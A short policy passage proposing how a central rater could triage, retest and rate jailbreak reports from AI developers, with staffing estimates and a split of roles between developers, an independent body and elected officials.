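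Staffing limits how many jailbreaks any central rater, public or independent, can test. Suppose it receives 100 reports a month, and two people need three days to reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other models. That is 600 working days a month, or about 30 full-time testers. If developers passed on only the reports they considered significant, say a tenth of them, three testers would be enough, but the developers' own ratings would then decide what the central rater saw. As a compromise, developers could send a one-page summary of every jailbreak, with their scores and the models they used for comparison, and the rater could retest all those scored high and a random sample of the rest. The sample would eventually reveal any developer that habitually scored too low.

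The fairest arrangement is probably to split the work. The developer would give a provisional rating within a day, an independent body (or CAISI, if it were independent enough) would check it, and elected officials would choose the response and be accountable for it. Developers would have to hand over their evidence quickly. Staff at NIST's vulnerability database already assume the worst about a software flaw when the vendor publishes no details. Under the same rule for jailbreaks, a developer that wanted a low rating would have to provide the evidence for it.
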